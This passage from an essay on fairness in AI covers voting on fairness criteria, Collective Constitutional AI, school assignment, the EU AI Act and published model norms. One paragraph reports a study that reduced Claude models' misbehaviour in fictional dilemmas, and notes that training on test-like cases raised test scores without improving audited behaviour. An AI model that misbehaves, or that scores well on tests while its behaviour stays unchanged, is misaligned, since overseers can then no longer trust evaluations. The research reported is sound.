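- Group 3: sufficiency, independence, separation

Two-thirds of voters prefer independence to separation, two-thirds prefer separation to sufficiency, and two-thirds prefer sufficiency to independence. Whichever criterion a developer adopts, a majority would prefer a different one. Gabriel cites theorems, beginning with the work of Condorcet and Kenneth Arrow, showing that every rule for combining rankings violates some condition that seems mild and reasonable.

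Discussion may help people find an option that was not on the list. Luo and colleagues put their 18 participants into three teams and asked each to agree on a criterion. One team relied on majority votes. Another accepted only unanimous decisions and reached a deadlock. Two people dominated the third team's debate. All three teams eventually combined conditional statistical parity with counterfactual fairness, and one also added similar treatment for similar people. A member of the first team suggested checking groups routinely and using the individual criterion when someone complained. This is sensible, but a developer would still need to know what to do when a model passes one check and fails the other.

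*Collective Constitutional AI* used voting to choose principles for a language model. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a model uses written principles to criticise and revise its own answers during training. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals. Researchers then turned the chosen statements into a constitution and trained a model on it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that this model performed at least as well as one trained on Anthropic's own principles.

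*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that such a process lets the majority rule. The selection method partly prevents this. It sorted participants into groups by how they voted, and scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose one group has 800 members and another has 200. If 90% of the first group and 30% of the second support a statement, it has 78% support overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A statement with 60% support in each group scores 0.36 and ranks higher. The method protects a minority only if its members vote differently enough to form a group. It also favours statements that few people dispute, so the constitution gives the least guidance on the most disputed questions.

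San Francisco's schools show what can go wrong when officials satisfy people's preferences without discussing what doing so should achieve. From 2011, families could rank schools anywhere in the city, and an algorithm assigned places to match their rankings as closely as possible. The district hoped this would make classrooms more diverse and access to good schools fairer. By 2018 the system had made segregation worse, and the school board voted to replace it.

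Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, used documents and interviews with parents to identify problems with having families rank schools. Researching 72 elementary schools took time that some families did not have. White, well-off parents favoured the same few schools, while parents without cars could not use distant ones. Schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice. A group representing African American parents wanted good programmes in poorer neighbourhoods, but families could not ask for these by ranking existing schools.

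Robertson and Salehi recommend letting families discuss the system's goals and rules, and technical work can help. In 2014 a doctoral student used simulations to show that giving local children priority over children from underserved neighbourhoods would make access less equal, and the district rejected that change.

### Law

A legislature has authority that a workshop of volunteers lacks, and it can compel companies to comply. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies as high-risk many systems used to recruit and promote workers, admit students and mark their work. Providers of these systems must examine the data for bias, manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

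The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in employment and education were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The Act does not specify which fairness criterion a provider must use, so a company that finds unequal error rates will have to decide whether they are acceptable and be ready to defend its decision.

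In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma and includes unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism among its examples of the ideas involved. But Bohren and colleagues treat systemic discrimination as something economists can measure, and Suk and Han use statistics to test for intersectional bias. A developer who follows the order has to decide whether such concepts are empirical or ideological, so neutrality is itself a contested value here.

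Laws differ between countries and change with governments, as the American retreat from disparate-impact rules shows. Gabriel accepts that models could follow the principles of justice of the society that uses them, provided those principles have the right kind of support. But he denies that governing a territory gives anyone the right to decide how AI is used there.

### Written norms for general-purpose models

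Developers of language models also write their own norms. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who must serve people with very different moral and political views. It says Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and usually keep its opinions to itself. OpenAI's Model Spec says the company's models should take an objective point of view, avoid stereotypes and reason consistently about similar cases. Both documents warn against presenting two sides as equal when the evidence clearly favours one.

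These norms are easier for the public to read and criticise than numerical weights. But asking a model to treat similar cases alike doesn't settle which cases are similar, as in the COMPAS dispute. Companies also write the norms themselves, so publishing them helps people object to the choice of values but doesn't give them a vote on it.

A written norm is useful only if it changes what the model does. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of training on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero in a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. When the researchers trained a model on cases like those in the test, its score on that test improved but its behaviour in separate audits did not. This suggests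 that a model can learn something more general from explanations of good conduct than from practising the right answers.

The later *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), which Jack Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team, is less encouraging. It reports that alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A company therefore still has to test how its model ranks applicants.

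### Fairness in a model with many uses

Choosing what to test for is harder when a model has no single task. Jacy Anthis and colleagues argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2025) that the usual fairness criteria either do not apply to general-purpose language models or become unmanageable. Developers cannot hide group membership from a model that reads ordinary text, because names, pronouns and dialect reveal it. Group fairness criteria need a defined population, a decision and often a true outcome. When a user asks for a poem or advice about a quarrel, there may be no decision to equalise across groups and no record of the right answer.

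Even where a criterion applies, a system that meets it for one employer may not meet it for another. The screen described earlier treated equally qualified people alike but had a lower true positive rate in group B, where more of the qualified applicants were close to the standard. If both groups' applicants at another firm were equally well qualified, the same screen would have equal true positive rates, so the developer could not certify it once for both firms. The same problem applies to a language model, which may have millions of users with different purposes.

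Anthis and colleagues recommend assessing fairness in particular contexts, with developers taking responsibility and the people affected taking part. Employers know more about their applicants than a model's developer does, but the developer can supply testing tools and say which uses it has checked.

A rule that a model must treat all groups identically would sometimes produce wrong answers. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Angelina Wang and colleagues give the example of the US military draft, which applies to men but not to women. A model that told both sexes the same thing about whether they could be drafted would misinform one of them. Their other examples concern harm. For instance, calling Muslims terrorists may do more damage than calling girls terrorists, because only the first insult draws on a common stereotype.

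Wang and colleagues tested ten models with about 16,000 questions to see whether they recognised differences that matter and avoided drawing distinctions that don't. The test separates questions of fact, such as who must register for the draft, from questions of value, such as which insult is worse. Evidence can correct an answer about the draft, but an answer about insults depends on a moral judgement that someone has to defend. Models that did well on existing fairness tests did not necessarily do well on this one, and common methods of reducing bias could make results worse. For instance, telling a model to ignore sex might improve its hiring decisions but lead it to answer the draft question incorrectly.
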